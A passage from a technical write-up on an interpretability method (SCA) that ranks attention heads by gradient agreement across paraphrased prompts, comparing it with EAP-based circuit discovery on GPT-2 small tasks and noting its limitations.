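where $U_u$ is the part of those directions that lies in the unit's own weights and $d_u$ is the number of those weights. The first factor is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel. The second measures how much of the shared directions the unit accounts for, relative to its size.

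Wording affects the gradients more on some tasks than on others. The ratio of the average distance between the gradients of two paraphrases to the average distance between those of two examples was 0.13 on one version of subject–verb agreement, 0.57 on IOI and 0.81 on a task about coloured objects. If the variation between paraphrases is independent, averaging five of them reduces it by a factor of about 2.2.

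The researchers compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL divergence by corrupting the heads each method ranked highest in GPT-2 small and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared. SCA did about as well as the EAP methods or better on the six tasks in the main comparison, and on four of them it beat all three within the first ten heads. On IOI, the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

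SCA also found nine heads in the first three layers that supported all twelve tasks tested, and small groups of later heads that mainly supported one task or a few related ones. This suggests that heads can be more task-specific than the circuits in Li and Subramani's study, where MLPs made up much of the overlap.

These comparisons test how well SCA ranks heads, not whether its rankings change less than EAP's when the prompts change. SCA scores heads and MLP matrices rather than edges, so it can't replace EAP where the connections matter. A direct test of consistency would run both methods on several sets of paraphrases and compare how much each method's rankings overlap across the sets. It would need to average EAP's scores over the same number of paraphrases as SCA's, since averaging alone could account for much of SCA's stability.
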